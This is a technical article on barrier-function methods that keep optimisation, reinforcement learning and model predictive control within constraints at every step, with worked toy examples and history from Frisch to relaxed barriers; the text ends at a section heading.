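# Barrier-function methods for keeping learning and control within safety constraints at every step

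## What it means to respect limits at every step

A barrier function is a term that an engineer adds to an objective before minimising it. Its value grows without bound as the decision approaches a limit, so the objective rises before an algorithm that starts inside the limits reaches one. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it for systems that must stay within their limits during tuning or training.

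A constraint is a limit written f_i(x) ≤ 0, where x is the decision (such as a machine setting or the parameters of a controller) and i runs from 1 to m, the number of constraints. A decision is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and strictly feasible if it satisfies every one with room to spare. The margin is the amount of room, −f_i(x). Under a temperature limit of 585 °C, a setting that produces 560 °C has a margin of 25 °C.

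In *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Maier, Rupenyan and colleagues (2020) let an algorithm choose the feed rate and cutting speed of a real grinder to minimize the production cost of tungsten carbide cutting inserts. The temperature had to stay below 585 °C, above which the workpiece burns, and surface roughness had to stay below 230 nanometres. At still higher temperatures, the grinding oil can ignite. The search converged after 12 trials, and the best setting, from the tenth trial, met both limits. The two random settings at the start did not, and later trials in poorly understood regions often violated at least one limit too.

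Spoiling a few inserts may be acceptable if the search finds a good setting, but breaking constraints is much harder to accept on a particle accelerator. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) adjusted the magnets of a proton accelerator in Switzerland under 224 constraints, mostly on beam losses, currents and temperatures. Breaking one of them can trip the protection system, which stops the beam and reduces operating time. In a test at low beam intensity, two search methods that ignored the constraints tripped it at the 12th and 19th steps. Kirschner and colleagues therefore distinguish constrained optimisation, where only the final answer must be feasible, from safe optimisation, where every trial must be feasible.

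### The vocabulary of control and learning

An example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car driving to a charging station, illustrates most of the terms. The **state** is everything about the system at a given moment that affects what happens next, which here means the car's position, speed and remaining charge. The **input**, called the action in reinforcement learning, is what the controller can set, such as the motor's torque. The **dynamics** are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and input, usually with some random disturbance such as wind.

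A **policy** is a rule that picks an input for each state, such as a neural network that takes position, speed and charge and returns a torque. When we optimize a policy, its parameters are the decision x. A **gradient step** changes those parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. The update is x_{k+1} = x_k − γg_k, where g_k is the gradient of the cost and γ is the step size. A step might make the car apply slightly less torque uphill. Each x_k is called an iterate.

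In control engineering, **cost** is the quantity the controller minimises, such as travel time. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward instead and uses "cost" for the quantity under a limit, such as energy use. A **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem in which the aim is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below d. For the car, that means arriving as early as possible while using no more than d kilowatt-hours, both on average. The margin of a policy is d minus its expected total cost.

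### Three meanings of "every step"

Researchers attach the phrase "at every step" to three different things, and a guarantee about one of them need not carry over to another.

For someone who writes optimisation algorithms, a step is an iterate. If the whole computation happens in a simulator, an infeasible iterate harms nobody.

When a robot is trained in the real world, every policy it runs counts as a step, including those it runs only to collect data. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, define safe exploration as requiring every policy in the algorithm's sequence of iterates to satisfy the constraints. A guarantee about iterates may not cover data collection. For example, if the current setting satisfies a constraint with a margin of 0.01 and the algorithm estimates a gradient by trying settings 0.02 to either side, one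 of those trials may violate the constraint. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend their guarantee to every measurement, with high probability.

For a passenger in a car, a step is a moment of the drive, and a limit on the expected total gives little assurance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy in every training episode to keep its expected cost within d. Many CMDP methods offer less, since they may violate the constraint until they converge. But the expectation is an average over starting states and disturbances, so individual drives can still exceed the limit. A policy that uses 30 kilowatt-hours on four drives out of five and 60 on the fifth averages 36, which satisfies a limit of 40 even though one driver in five is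 stranded.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, from limits on expected totals to limits that hold at each time step with probability one. Even the strictest defines only which policies are acceptable. The algorithm determines whether the policies a learner runs during training are acceptable too. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability one both during and after training.

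### Penalties, prices and barriers

A toy problem shows how the main ways of handling a constraint differ. A machine runs best at the setting x = 2 but overheats above x = 1. The task is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x − 1 ≤ 0, and the answer is x = 1.

An exterior penalty adds a term to the cost when the limit is violated, for instance c·(x − 1)² when x exceeds 1. The term is zero inside the limit, so it has no effect until a violation has happened. The minimum of the new cost lies at x = 1 + 1/(1 + c), which is 1.5 for c = 1, 1.1 for c = 9 and 1.01 for c = 99. Raising c shrinks the overshoot but never removes it, and a very large c makes the problem numerically difficult. However, the method can start anywhere, feasible or not.

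A primal-dual method, also called a Lagrangian method, adds λ(x − 1) and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation, which rises while the safety cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is conservative. In the toy problem, the best setting for a given λ is x = 2 − λ/2, and the correct λ is 2. If λ starts at zero and changes by three times the violation after each round, the settings are 2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875 and 1.06, which alternate above and below the limit. If λ changes by only one times the violation, the swings disappear, but the settings 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 are all too hot. A high enough starting λ would have kept this small example within the limit. In a real problem, nobody knows the correct λ beforehand, and the method does not guarantee that the settings it tries along the way will stay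 within the limit.

The same behaviour occurs in reinforcement learning. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), oscillation keeps the individual iterates of Lagrangian methods from being even approximately feasible. Many proofs don't capture this because they sum violations over the whole run, so episodes that stay well within a constraint offset episodes that violate it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) reports experiments in which this cancellation occurs, on a problem with five states and five actions. With the plain primal-dual method, errors counted without cancellation can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes. A regularised version avoids this growth.

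Engineers have reduced the oscillation by using methods from control theory to update the Lagrange multiplier, based on the size and trend of the violation as well as its accumulated total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still find oscillation and frequent violations in these controllers, and report that their own design cuts violations by up to 74%. That is a substantial improvement from a method that is easy to add to existing training code, but a machine that must never overheat needs a method that prevents every violation.

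A barrier acts while x is still within the limit. The logarithmic barrier adds −η log(1 − x) to the toy cost, where the barrier parameter η sets its weight. With η = 0.1, the barrier's slope is 0.1 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.9 and 10 at x = 0.99, so the push away from the limit becomes steep before any violation. The minimum of the combined cost is near x = 0.95, a little short of the true answer, and a smaller η brings it closer.

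A gradient step can still jump over the barrier. Plain gradient descent on the combined cost, starting from x = 0 with a fixed step size of 0.1, moves x to 0.39, 0.70, 0.92 and then 1.01. The last step skips the steep part of the barrier and lands where the logarithm is undefined.

That possibility helps to explain why researchers classify interior-point methods, the family of algorithms that grew out of barriers, in different ways. Kirschner and colleagues list them among the methods that tolerate infeasible trials, while Usmanova and colleagues call them feasible "by definition". Both descriptions can be fair, because a solver that works with known formulas can compute a trial point beyond the limit, detect the problem and shorten the step without doing any harm. On a grinder or an accelerator, trying that point would already violate the limit.

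### What an every-step guarantee needs

The starting point must be strictly feasible and known to be so. Usmanova and colleagues assume a known start at which every margin is at least some β > 0, since otherwise the first trial could be unsafe. The grinder's two random opening settings carried this risk. A start exactly on the limit also fails, because the margin there is zero, which makes the logarithmic barrier infinite and leaves no room for a trial in an unknown direction.

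In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is a safe initial policy. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below d by a fixed amount under every version of the dynamics that prior knowledge allows. Such a policy can come from earlier data, or from a simulator if there is a trustworthy bound on how far it departs from reality. This demanding assumption rules out learning from scratch on the real system. Lagrange multiplier and penalty methods don't require it, which is an advantage where violations during training are acceptable.

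Knowing that the starting setting is safe is not enough to guarantee that the next one is safe without a bound on how fast the constraints can change. The usual bound is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that a constraint value can change per unit of change in the decision. If temperature rises by at most 20 °C per unit of feed rate and is 40 °C below its limit, then any change of less than two units is safe, whatever the shape of the temperature curve. Without such a bound, a constraint could exceed its limit between two neighbouring settings, and no number of past measurements would rule this out.

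The bound also has to be correct. In a run at full beam intensity, one of the constraint-aware methods that Kirschner and colleagues tested tripped the accelerator's protection system, and they stopped the run after 110 steps. The method relied on a statistical model, whose assumed smoothness served the same purpose as L. For that run, they had set the safety margin to zero and combined the 224 signals by taking their maximum, which may not have been as smooth as the model assumed. They suspect that the model's confidence intervals were wrong, though noise in a signal close to its limit could also explain the trip.

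Finally, the step size has to be small enough to keep the next iterate strictly feasible. A simple rule caps the length of each move, γ‖g‖, at the smallest margin divided by 2L. No constraint can then rise by more than half of that margin, so every constraint keeps at least half of the margin it had. Usmanova and colleagues use a less cautious version that also bounds how quickly the slope of each constraint changes. Because their measurements are noisy, they compute the step from a pessimistic estimate of the margin, and the guarantee holds except with a small probability p.

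In the toy problem, L = 1, so the rule limits each move to half the remaining margin. With the same barrier and nominal step size as before, the search never reaches 1. The settings become 0.39, 0.695, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.96, and then the barrier's slope moves the next one back to 0.94.

Usmanova and colleagues' safety proof for their step size does not depend on the step's direction, so any algorithm that caps its steps this way stays feasible, with or without a barrier. The barrier helps the search keep making progress. Without it, a search that heads straight for a limit repeatedly halves its margin, and its permitted steps shrink with the margin. With several constraints, it can stall against one of them far from the best setting. The barrier steers the search away as it nears a limit, which keeps the margins and steps from shrinking to nothing. Usmanova and colleagues prove that every margin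 stays above a fixed multiple of η with high probability, provided that the constraints' gradients meet a further condition near the limits and the measurements are sufficiently accurate.

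## 1955 to 1994: interior-point methods and the choice of barrier parameter

### The first barrier methods

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch devised the logarithmic barrier for linear programming, a new tool that economists of the 1950s hoped to use for planning production and trade. In a linear program, the objective and every constraint are linear in the decision variables. The feasible region has flat sides, and if an optimum exists, at least one lies at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner along the region's edges. Frisch's method stays in the interior. It adds the logarithm of each constraint's margin to the objective, as "a sort of radar" that keeps the search from hitting the boundary.

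Bjerkholt, in *Ragnar Frisch and the origin of linear programming*, lists a Norwegian memorandum on Frisch's interior-point method dated 18 October 1953. Reference works usually cite a memorandum of 1955, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics does in *Interior-point methods in mathematical programming*, but the English texts of that year summarized talks that Frisch gave in Paris. He had worked through an example with 22 variables by April 1954, but he gave no exact proofs and published little of the work.

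Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick supplied the theory in a 1968 book that covered nonlinear as well as linear problems. They showed that if η falls steadily to zero, the solutions for successive values of η converge to the solution of the original problem. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares their barrier to an invisible dog fence that gives a stronger shock as the dog nears the edge of the yard. He credits Fiacco and McCormick with inventing interior-point methods, while Bjerkholt and Flåm (2014), in *Ragnar Frisch and interior-point methods*, call Frisch a pioneer of them.

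### The central path and the suboptimality gap

Write f₀(x) for the cost. For a given η, the barrier problem is to minimise

f₀(x) − η Σ log(−f_i(x)).

We call its solution x*(η) and assume for now that each η has exactly one. As η falls, x*(η) traces a curve, called the **central path**, through the interior of the feasible region. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describes each point on the path as a balance of forces. The cost function pulls the decision towards lower cost, and each constraint pushes it away from that constraint's limit. For a linear constraint, the push is inversely proportional to the distance from the limit. Lowering η weakens every push, so the balance point moves closer to the limits that stop the cost from falling further.

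A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the cost and all m constraints are convex and smooth, and at least one decision is strictly feasible, there is a simple bound on how far the cost at x*(η) can lie above the true optimum. The proof takes five steps.

1. At x*(η), the slope of the barrier objective is zero. Differentiating the logarithms gives ∇f₀ + Σ (η/margin_i) ∇f_i = 0.
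2. Set λ_i = η/margin_i. The equation now also states that L(x) = f₀(x) + Σ λ_i f_i(x) has zero slope at x*(η). L is the Lagrangian, the cost with a price λ_i on each constraint.
3. Each λ_i is positive, so L is a sum of convex functions and is itself convex. A convex function with zero slope at a point has its minimum there, so no decision gives a lower value of L than x*(η) does.
4. At the true optimum, every f_i is zero or negative, so the priced terms can only lower L. The true optimal cost is therefore at least as large as L at that point, which in turn is at least L(x*(η)).
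5. At x*(η), each term λ_i f_i equals −(η/margin_i) × margin_i = −η. Hence L(x*(η)) = f₀(x*(η)) − mη.

The true optimal cost is thus at least f₀(x*(η)) − mη, so the suboptimality gap is at most mη. Computing this bound doesn't require knowing the true optimum, which makes it a practical stopping rule. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 on a convex problem with 224 constraints, as many as the accelerator had, an engineer needs η of about 0.000045.

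The third step uses convexity to conclude that a point of zero slope is a global minimum. Without convexity, the gap can be far larger than the bound. Suppose a machine has one constraint and a cost curve with two valleys, both well inside the limit, with minimum costs of 3 and 1. A search with η = 0.01 can settle in the higher valley, where the gap is about 2, or 200 times the bound, and lowering η further will not help. The training objective of a neural network is usually non-convex, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a neural-network policy.

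The bound also assumes that the solver has reached x*(η), and it can overstate the gap when many constraints are irrelevant. Adding the constraint x ≥ −100 to the toy problem from the previous section would double the bound but leave the gap almost unchanged.

### A worked example

The toy problem was to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, with the answer at x = 1 and a cost there of 1. Let s = 1 − x be the margin. The cost is then (1 + s)², and the barrier objective is (1 + s)² − η log s. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2(1 + s) = η/s, or

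2s² + 2s = η.

The positive solution is s = (√(1 + 2η) − 1)/2. The suboptimality gap is (1 + s)² − 1 = 2s + s². The second derivative of the barrier objective is 2 + η/s².

| η | Setting x | Margin s | Gap | Bound mη | Multiplier λ = η/s | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 1 | 2.73 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.1 | 2.10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 406 |

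The gap here is exactly η − s², so the bound is almost tight when the margin is small. The multiplier approaches 2, the correct value, which the Lagrangian method in the previous section reached only by trial and error.

As the last column shows, the objective becomes more sharply curved at its minimum as accuracy improves. For small η, the margin is about η/2 and the curvature about 4/η, so each tenfold gain in accuracy makes the curvature roughly ten times larger. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can settle at a minimum only if the step size is less than 2 divided by the curvature. This maximum is 0.21 for η = 1, 0.044 for η = 0.1 and 0.0049 for η = 0.01. In the previous section, where η was 0.1, the step size of 0.1 that carried the search past the constraint was more than twice the maximum.

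Small steps slow the adjustment of every other setting. Suppose the machine has a second setting y, which adds (y − 3)² to the cost and is far from any limit. The curvature in y is always 2. If the step size is 1 divided by the curvature in x, reducing the error in y by a factor of ten takes 10 steps for η = 1, 52 for η = 0.1 and 467 for η = 0.01. Mathematicians call a problem ill-conditioned when its curvature differs greatly between directions.

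Newton's method is much less sensitive to ill-conditioning. It fits a quadratic to the objective's slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. The fit is accurate only near the current point, and if that point is far from the limit, the quadratic may barely reflect the barrier. At x = 0 with η = 0.01, the barrier has a slope of 0.01 and the cost a slope of −4. The full Newton step goes to x = 1.985, close to where the machine would run best if it could not overheat.

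### Lowering η in stages

The usual remedy is to begin with a large η and lower it in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe this as a loop. The solver starts from a strictly feasible point and minimises the barrier objective for the current η. If mη is below the required accuracy, it stops. Otherwise, it divides η by a fixed factor and repeats.

The size of that factor affects how far a Newton step goes. In the toy problem, the solution for η = 1 is x = 0.634. If the solver halves η, one full Newton step from there leads to x = 0.872, which is still within the limit. If it divides η by ten, a full step leads to x = 1.53, which is outside the limit, so the solver has to shorten the step. The more often it does so, the more Newton steps each stage takes.

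Small factors avoid this problem but require more stages. For a linear program with 100 constraints, reducing the bound from 100 to 0.000001 takes 194 stages if the solver divides η by 1.1 each time, and eight if it divides η by ten. Boyd and Vandenberghe give 10 or 20 as typical factors and report that the total number of Newton steps is usually in the tens and changes little for factors above 10. They also solved 100 random linear programs at each of a range of sizes, from 10 to 1,000 constraints, and found that the number of steps grew very slowly with size.

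### Decline and return

These good results came from later solvers. In the 1960s, engineers often used barrier methods for problems with nonlinear constraints. *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (Wright, 2005) reports that newer, seemingly more efficient methods had almost completely displaced them by the end of the 1970s. The replacements included augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine multipliers with a penalty for violations.

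Ill-conditioning was one reason for the decline. Each Newton step requires solving a system of linear equations built from the curvatures, and large differences between those curvatures can magnify rounding errors. Numerical analysts later found that these errors do little harm in practice, particularly in solvers that compute the multipliers alongside the decision.

Shanno, who wrote some of the later solvers, gives more practical reasons. Fiacco and McCormick's program had no good rule for lowering η and had trouble with non-convex objectives. It needed a feasible starting point, which was often as hard to find as the solution. Computers of the time also had too little memory for the linear equations that large problems produce. Most of these obstacles were not caused by the barrier itself, so better hardware and linear algebra could remove them.

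Interest returned in 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a new interior algorithm for linear programming. He proved that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method has no such guarantee, and on some artificial problems its effort grows exponentially. Leonid Khachiyan had proved a polynomial bound for a different algorithm in 1979, but that algorithm was far too slow to use. Karmarkar claimed that his was also 50 or 100 times faster than the best simplex programs.

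Many researchers doubted Karmarkar's claim when he presented it at a conference in Boston in 1985. At the same meeting, Margaret Wright presented a proof that his algorithm is a special case of the logarithmic barrier method, with a particular choice of barrier parameter. Most specialists had given up on this older method. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, nevertheless obtained a patent in 1988 and, by Shanno's account, claimed that it covered interior-point methods in general. When Shanno and his colleagues later produced a commercial solver, they called it a "barrier" code, a word that the patent didn't cover.

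The revival of barrier methods left a theoretical puzzle, which Nemirovski (1996) explains in his lecture notes, *Interior Point Polynomial Time Methods in Convex Programming*. The classical theory of Newton's method guarantees fast convergence only in a region near the minimum, and this region is smaller when the curvature changes more sharply. As η falls, the minimum moves towards the boundary, where the curvature changes more sharply, so the region shrinks. According to this theory, each extra digit of accuracy should take more computation than the last.

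James Renegar in 1986, and Clovis Gonzaga soon afterwards, proved that this does not happen for linear programs with a logarithmic barrier. In the version that Nemirovski presents, the solver repeatedly divides η by 1 + 0.001/√m and takes one Newton step. The iterates stay strictly feasible and close enough to the central path to keep the gap below 2mη, twice the bound for exact solutions. The number of steps per digit of accuracy is proportional to √m and doesn't rise as the search nears the boundary. However, the constant 0.001 is very conservative. With 100 constraints, η shrinks by about 0.01% per step, so each further digit takes about 23,000 steps. Practical solvers lower η much faster than the proof allows.

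### Self-concordance and the Dikin ellipsoid

Yurii Nesterov identified in 1988 what makes the logarithmic barrier behave so well, and with Arkadi Nemirovski he built a general theory on it, which they published as a book in 1994. The central idea is to measure changes in curvature relative to the curvature itself. A smooth convex function F on the interior of a set is **self-concordant** if it grows without bound towards the boundary and satisfies

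|F‴| ≤ 2 (F″)^(3/2)

at every interior point, where F″ and F‴ are its second and third derivatives along any straight line through that point. The curvature may therefore change quickly only where it is already large.

The barrier −log s has second derivative 1/s² and a third derivative of size 2/s³, so it satisfies the self-concordance inequality |f‴| ≤ 2(f″)^(3/2) with equality at every margin s > 0. Linear and convex quadratic functions also satisfy the inequality because their third derivative is zero, and sums of self-concordant functions are self-concordant. A problem with linear constraints and a linear or convex quadratic cost therefore has a self-concordant barrier objective once the solver divides that objective by the barrier parameter η.

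The same curvature gives a way to measure steps. The local norm of a step h from x is the square root of the second derivative of F along h, √(hᵀF″(x)h), where F″(x) is now the matrix of second derivatives. With one linear constraint and the barrier −log s, this norm equals the size of the change in the margin divided by the margin. With several linear constraints, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of these fractions, one for each constraint.

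The points within a local distance of one from x form the **Dikin ellipsoid**, named after Ilya Dikin, who published an interior method for linear programming in the Soviet Union in 1967. Every point in it is strictly feasible. With linear constraints, this is because the squared fractions add up to less than one, so each fraction is below one and no constraint can lose its whole margin.

For other constraints, Nemirovski proves by contradiction that a step with a local norm below one cannot cross the boundary. If it did, self-concordance would keep the barrier F below a finite bound all along the step up to the crossing, but F must grow without bound as the step approaches the boundary. Self-concordance also limits how much the curvature can change along the step. After a step of local length one half, the curvature is between a quarter and four times its original value, so Newton's quadratic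 approximation remains useful.

In the toy problem, the margin at the solution for η = 1 is 0.366. Halving η gives a Newton step of length 0.238, or 0.65 in the local norm of the barrier, so the theory guarantees that the step stays within the limit. Dividing η by ten gives a step of length 0.895, or 2.4 in the local norm. This step has no such guarantee, and it crosses the limit.

The ellipsoid can also permit much longer moves than a rule that treats all directions alike. Suppose two settings, x₁ and x₂, have separate upper limits, with margins of 10 and 0.1. The rule in the previous section, which caps each move at the smallest margin divided by 2L, allows a move of 0.05 in any direction when L = 1. The Dikin ellipsoid allows x₁ to rise by 6 and x₂ by 0.07 in the same move, since 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85, which is less than 1. The solver can therefore move far alongside a limit even when it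 is very close to that limit.

### Why the guarantee needs known constraints

The Dikin ellipsoid guarantees that any step inside it stays feasible, without a Lipschitz constant or a trial at the new point. This seems useful for a machine that must never overheat, but the guarantee requires a self-concordant barrier, and constructing one requires knowing the shape of the whole feasible set.

Suppose the limit is x⁴ ≤ 1. An engineer who knows this formula can rewrite it as −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and use the self-concordant barrier −log(1 − x) − log(1 + x). The barrier's curvature at x = 0 is 2, so the ellipsoid allows moves of up to 0.71 in either direction.

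Now suppose that the engineer can only run the machine and measure how close it is to the limit. At x = 0, the margin is 1, and the slope and curvature of the constraint are both zero. The obvious barrier, minus the logarithm of the measured margin, also has zero curvature there. Every step therefore has a local norm of zero, and the ellipsoid of supposedly safe points includes x = 2, where x⁴ is 16 and the limit is 1. The measurements are accurate, but the calculation fails because −log(1 − x⁴) is not self-concordant, which the engineer cannot detect from any measurement at x = 0.

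Nemirovski draws the same distinction in general terms. Interior-point methods start with "complete global information" about the problem, given by the coefficients in its formulas, while other algorithms learn about it one query at a time. A learner on a real machine also learns one query at a time, so it needs a Lipschitz constant and a cap on its steps.

### Solvers that start outside the limits

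When the constraints are known, a solver can find a strictly feasible starting point by solving a preliminary problem, called phase I. The solver adds a variable v, relaxes every constraint to f_i(x) ≤ v, and minimises v. It can start from any x if v is large enough, so phase I deliberately tries infeasible decisions during the search. Once v is negative, x is strictly feasible for the original problem. If the lowest possible v is positive, no feasible decision exists.

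Many modern solvers skip this stage and accept infeasible iterates in the main search too. These primal-dual interior-point solvers use Newton's method to update the decision and the multipliers together, unlike the Lagrangian methods in the previous section. They replace f_i(x) ≤ 0 with f_i(x) + v_i = 0, where v_i is a slack variable that must stay positive. The barrier keeps the slack variables positive, but the equations may not hold until the end. In the toy problem, such a solver could start at x = 3 with v = 1, where the slack is positive but the machine would be far above its limit.

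Shanno reports that the standard solvers for linear programming now approach feasibility and optimality at the same time. The change made them faster and easier to start, and it did no harm in planning problems where only the final answer is used. An engineer who plans to run each iterate on a real system cannot assume that an interior-point solver will keep the iterates feasible. Even a controller that runs only the final answer may have to act before the solver has finished, so some designers of predictive controllers use relaxed barriers, which remain finite when a constraint is violated.

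## From 2004: barrier terms in predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a machine by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At each sampling instant, the controller measures the state and uses a model of the machine to find the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective function over the next N steps. It applies only the first input, then measures and plans again at the next instant, which lets it correct for disturbances and errors in the model. On a fast machine, the solver may have only a few hundredths of a second for each plan.

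In *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, Feller and Ebenbauer (2015) test their controllers on a system that behaves like a cart on a track. We can read its numbers in metres and seconds. The state is the cart's position and speed, and the input is its acceleration, which the controller sets every 0.1 seconds. The aim is to bring the cart to rest at position 0. The position must stay between −2 and 3, the speed must not exceed 0.8 in either direction, and the acceleration must stay between −2 and 1. Each plan covers 10 steps, or one second.

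Control engineers write x for the state, so x_k now means the state predicted k steps ahead. The decision is the whole sequence of inputs u_0, …, u_{N−1}, and its cost is

Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k) + F(x_N), summed over k = 0, …, N−1.

The stage cost ℓ penalises effort and distance from the target. For the cart, it is the position squared, plus 0.1 times the speed squared, plus the acceleration squared. The terminal cost F represents the cost of everything after the last planned step. Many designs also require the last predicted state to lie in a **terminal set**, a region around the target where a simple fixed rule can bring the system to the target without breaking any limit.

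### Barrier terms and the recentred barrier

Adrian Wills and William Heath introduced barrier-based predictive control in 2004. They moved the constraints into the cost, so the stage cost becomes ℓ(x_k, u_k) + ηB_x(x_k) + ηB_u(u_k) and the terminal cost becomes F(x_N) + ηB_f(x_N). The functions B_x, B_u and B_f are logarithmic barriers for the state limits, the input limits and the terminal set. Since the model gives every predicted state in terms of the inputs, the resulting problem is smooth and has no constraints.

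Barrier-based predictive control usually keeps η fixed as part of the controller's design, whereas an interior-point solver lowers it towards zero while computing each plan. The bound mη from the previous section limits how much a plain barrier adds to the cost of one plan, but it doesn't show that a long series of such plans brings the cart to rest.

A plain barrier can keep the cart from settling on its target. The barrier for the acceleration limits, −log(1 − u) − log(u + 2), is lowest midway between them, at u = −0.5, and has a slope of 0.5 at u = 0. With η = 0.01, the input's part of the cost, u² plus the barrier term, is lowest at about u = −0.0025. The position limits have a similar effect, because their barrier is lowest at 0.5 metres. As a result, when the cart is already at rest on its target, applying zero acceleration no longer minimises the cost.

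Wills and Heath's remedy was the **recentred barrier**,

B(z) − B(0) − ∇B(0)ᵀz,

where z is the state or the input and the target is at z = 0. Subtracting B(0) makes the value at the target zero, and subtracting the linear term makes the slope there zero. For the cart's acceleration, the result is −log(1 − u) − log(u + 2) + log 2 − u/2. This function is convex, so it is positive everywhere except at u = 0, and it still grows without bound at both limits. Feller and Ebenbauer also use another version, which changes the weights of the logarithms until their slopes cancel. Here, doubling the weight of log(u + 2) is enough.

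The proof of stability depends on this property. A target is asymptotically stable if a system that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. The standard way to prove this is to find a **Lyapunov function**, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreases at every step. In predictive control, the natural candidate is J(x), the cost of the best plan from state x. With a plain barrier, J may be lowest somewhere other than the target, in which case it is not a Lyapunov function. Recentring makes J zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it remains to prove that J decreases at every step.

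### Recursive feasibility and its limits

A state can satisfy every limit and still make a violation unavoidable. If the cart is at 2.9 metres and moving at 0.8 metres per second towards the end of the track, it reaches 3.02 metres even under full braking. A controller therefore needs **recursive feasibility**, the property that if it can find a feasible plan now, it can also find one at every later step.

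The terminal set provides this property. Suppose the current plan is strictly feasible and ends inside the set. One step later, the controller can drop the input it has just applied, keep the others and add an input from the fixed rule u = Kx. The designer chooses the set so that, inside it, this rule satisfies every limit and keeps the state in the set. The new plan is therefore strictly feasible too, and the same argument applies at each later step.

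Comparing the extended plan with the old one also shows that J falls. The extended plan leaves out the cost of the step just taken and adds the cost of one more step at the end. The designer makes the terminal cost steep enough that it falls during the extra step by at least that step's cost, including the barrier terms. This requires a quadratic function that lies above the barriers. No quadratic can stay above them all the way to the limits, where they are infinite, but one can within a smaller region around the target, so the terminal set has to lie inside that region.

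With these ingredients, Feller and Ebenbauer prove that the system converges to its target from any strictly feasible start and satisfies every limit strictly along the way. This holds for any fixed barrier parameter η > 0. The proof requires a linear system with an exact model, no disturbances and a solver that finds the best plan every time.

Suppose the cart is moving at 0.79 metres per second when a gust raises its speed by 0.02 to 0.81. The margin is now −0.01, so the logarithm is undefined. Every plan starts from this speed, so no plan has a defined cost and the controller has nothing to minimise. Dropping the barrier term for the current state would help here, since braking can bring the next speed below 0.8. It would not help after a gust that raised the speed to 1.01, because even full braking would leave the next speed at 0.81. A faulty sensor reading can cause the same failure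 when the cart is well within its limits.

Conventional predictive control, which keeps the limits as explicit constraints, has the same weakness. Predictive control barrier functions, a later technique, also handle states outside the limits, but making the cost finite there is the remedy closest to the original barrier.

### The relaxed barrier

A **relaxed barrier** follows the logarithm while the margin is comfortable and then switches to a curve that continues past the limit. Write s for the margin and δ > 0 for the relaxation parameter. The usual version is

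- −log s, if s > δ;
- ½[((s − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − log δ, if s ≤ δ.

The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature at s = δ, so the join is smooth enough for Newton's method. The second piece is a quadratic with curvature 1/δ², defined for every margin, positive or negative. Optimisation researchers proposed quadratic extensions of this kind in the early 1990s. John Hauser and Alessandro Saccon generalised them to higher-degree polynomials in 2006 and used them to plan trajectories. Reinforcement-learning researchers have since adopted similar smoothed barriers for policies that may violate their constraints.

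At zero margin, the relaxed barrier equals 1.5 − log δ. This is 3.8 for δ = 0.1 and 8.4 for δ = 0.001, so making δ a hundred times smaller only slightly more than doubles the value. The difference is greater beyond the limit, where a violation of 0.01 raises the barrier by a further 0.2 if δ = 0.1 and by 70 if δ = 0.001. A small δ therefore penalizes violations heavily, but the penalty stays finite. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 also raises the barrier's largest curvature from 100 to 1,000,000, which makes the problem harder to solve.

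The toy problem from the previous sections, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, where x is the machine's setting, shows when a violation occurs. With η = 0.1, the strict barrier gives x = 0.952, a margin of 0.048. If δ is smaller than that margin, the relaxed barrier gives the same answer, because the solution lies on the logarithmic piece. With δ = 0.1, the answer moves to x = 1, exactly on the limit. With δ = 0.2, it moves to x = 1.22, which violates the constraint.

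At the limit, the relaxed barrier, weighted by η, has a slope of size 2η/δ. The cost pulls the machine towards the limit with a slope of 2, so the machine stays within its limit only if δ is no larger than η. In a predictive controller, the size of the corresponding pull depends on where the system starts and how fast it is moving, so a value of δ that works from one state may be too large from another.

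### How large a violation can be

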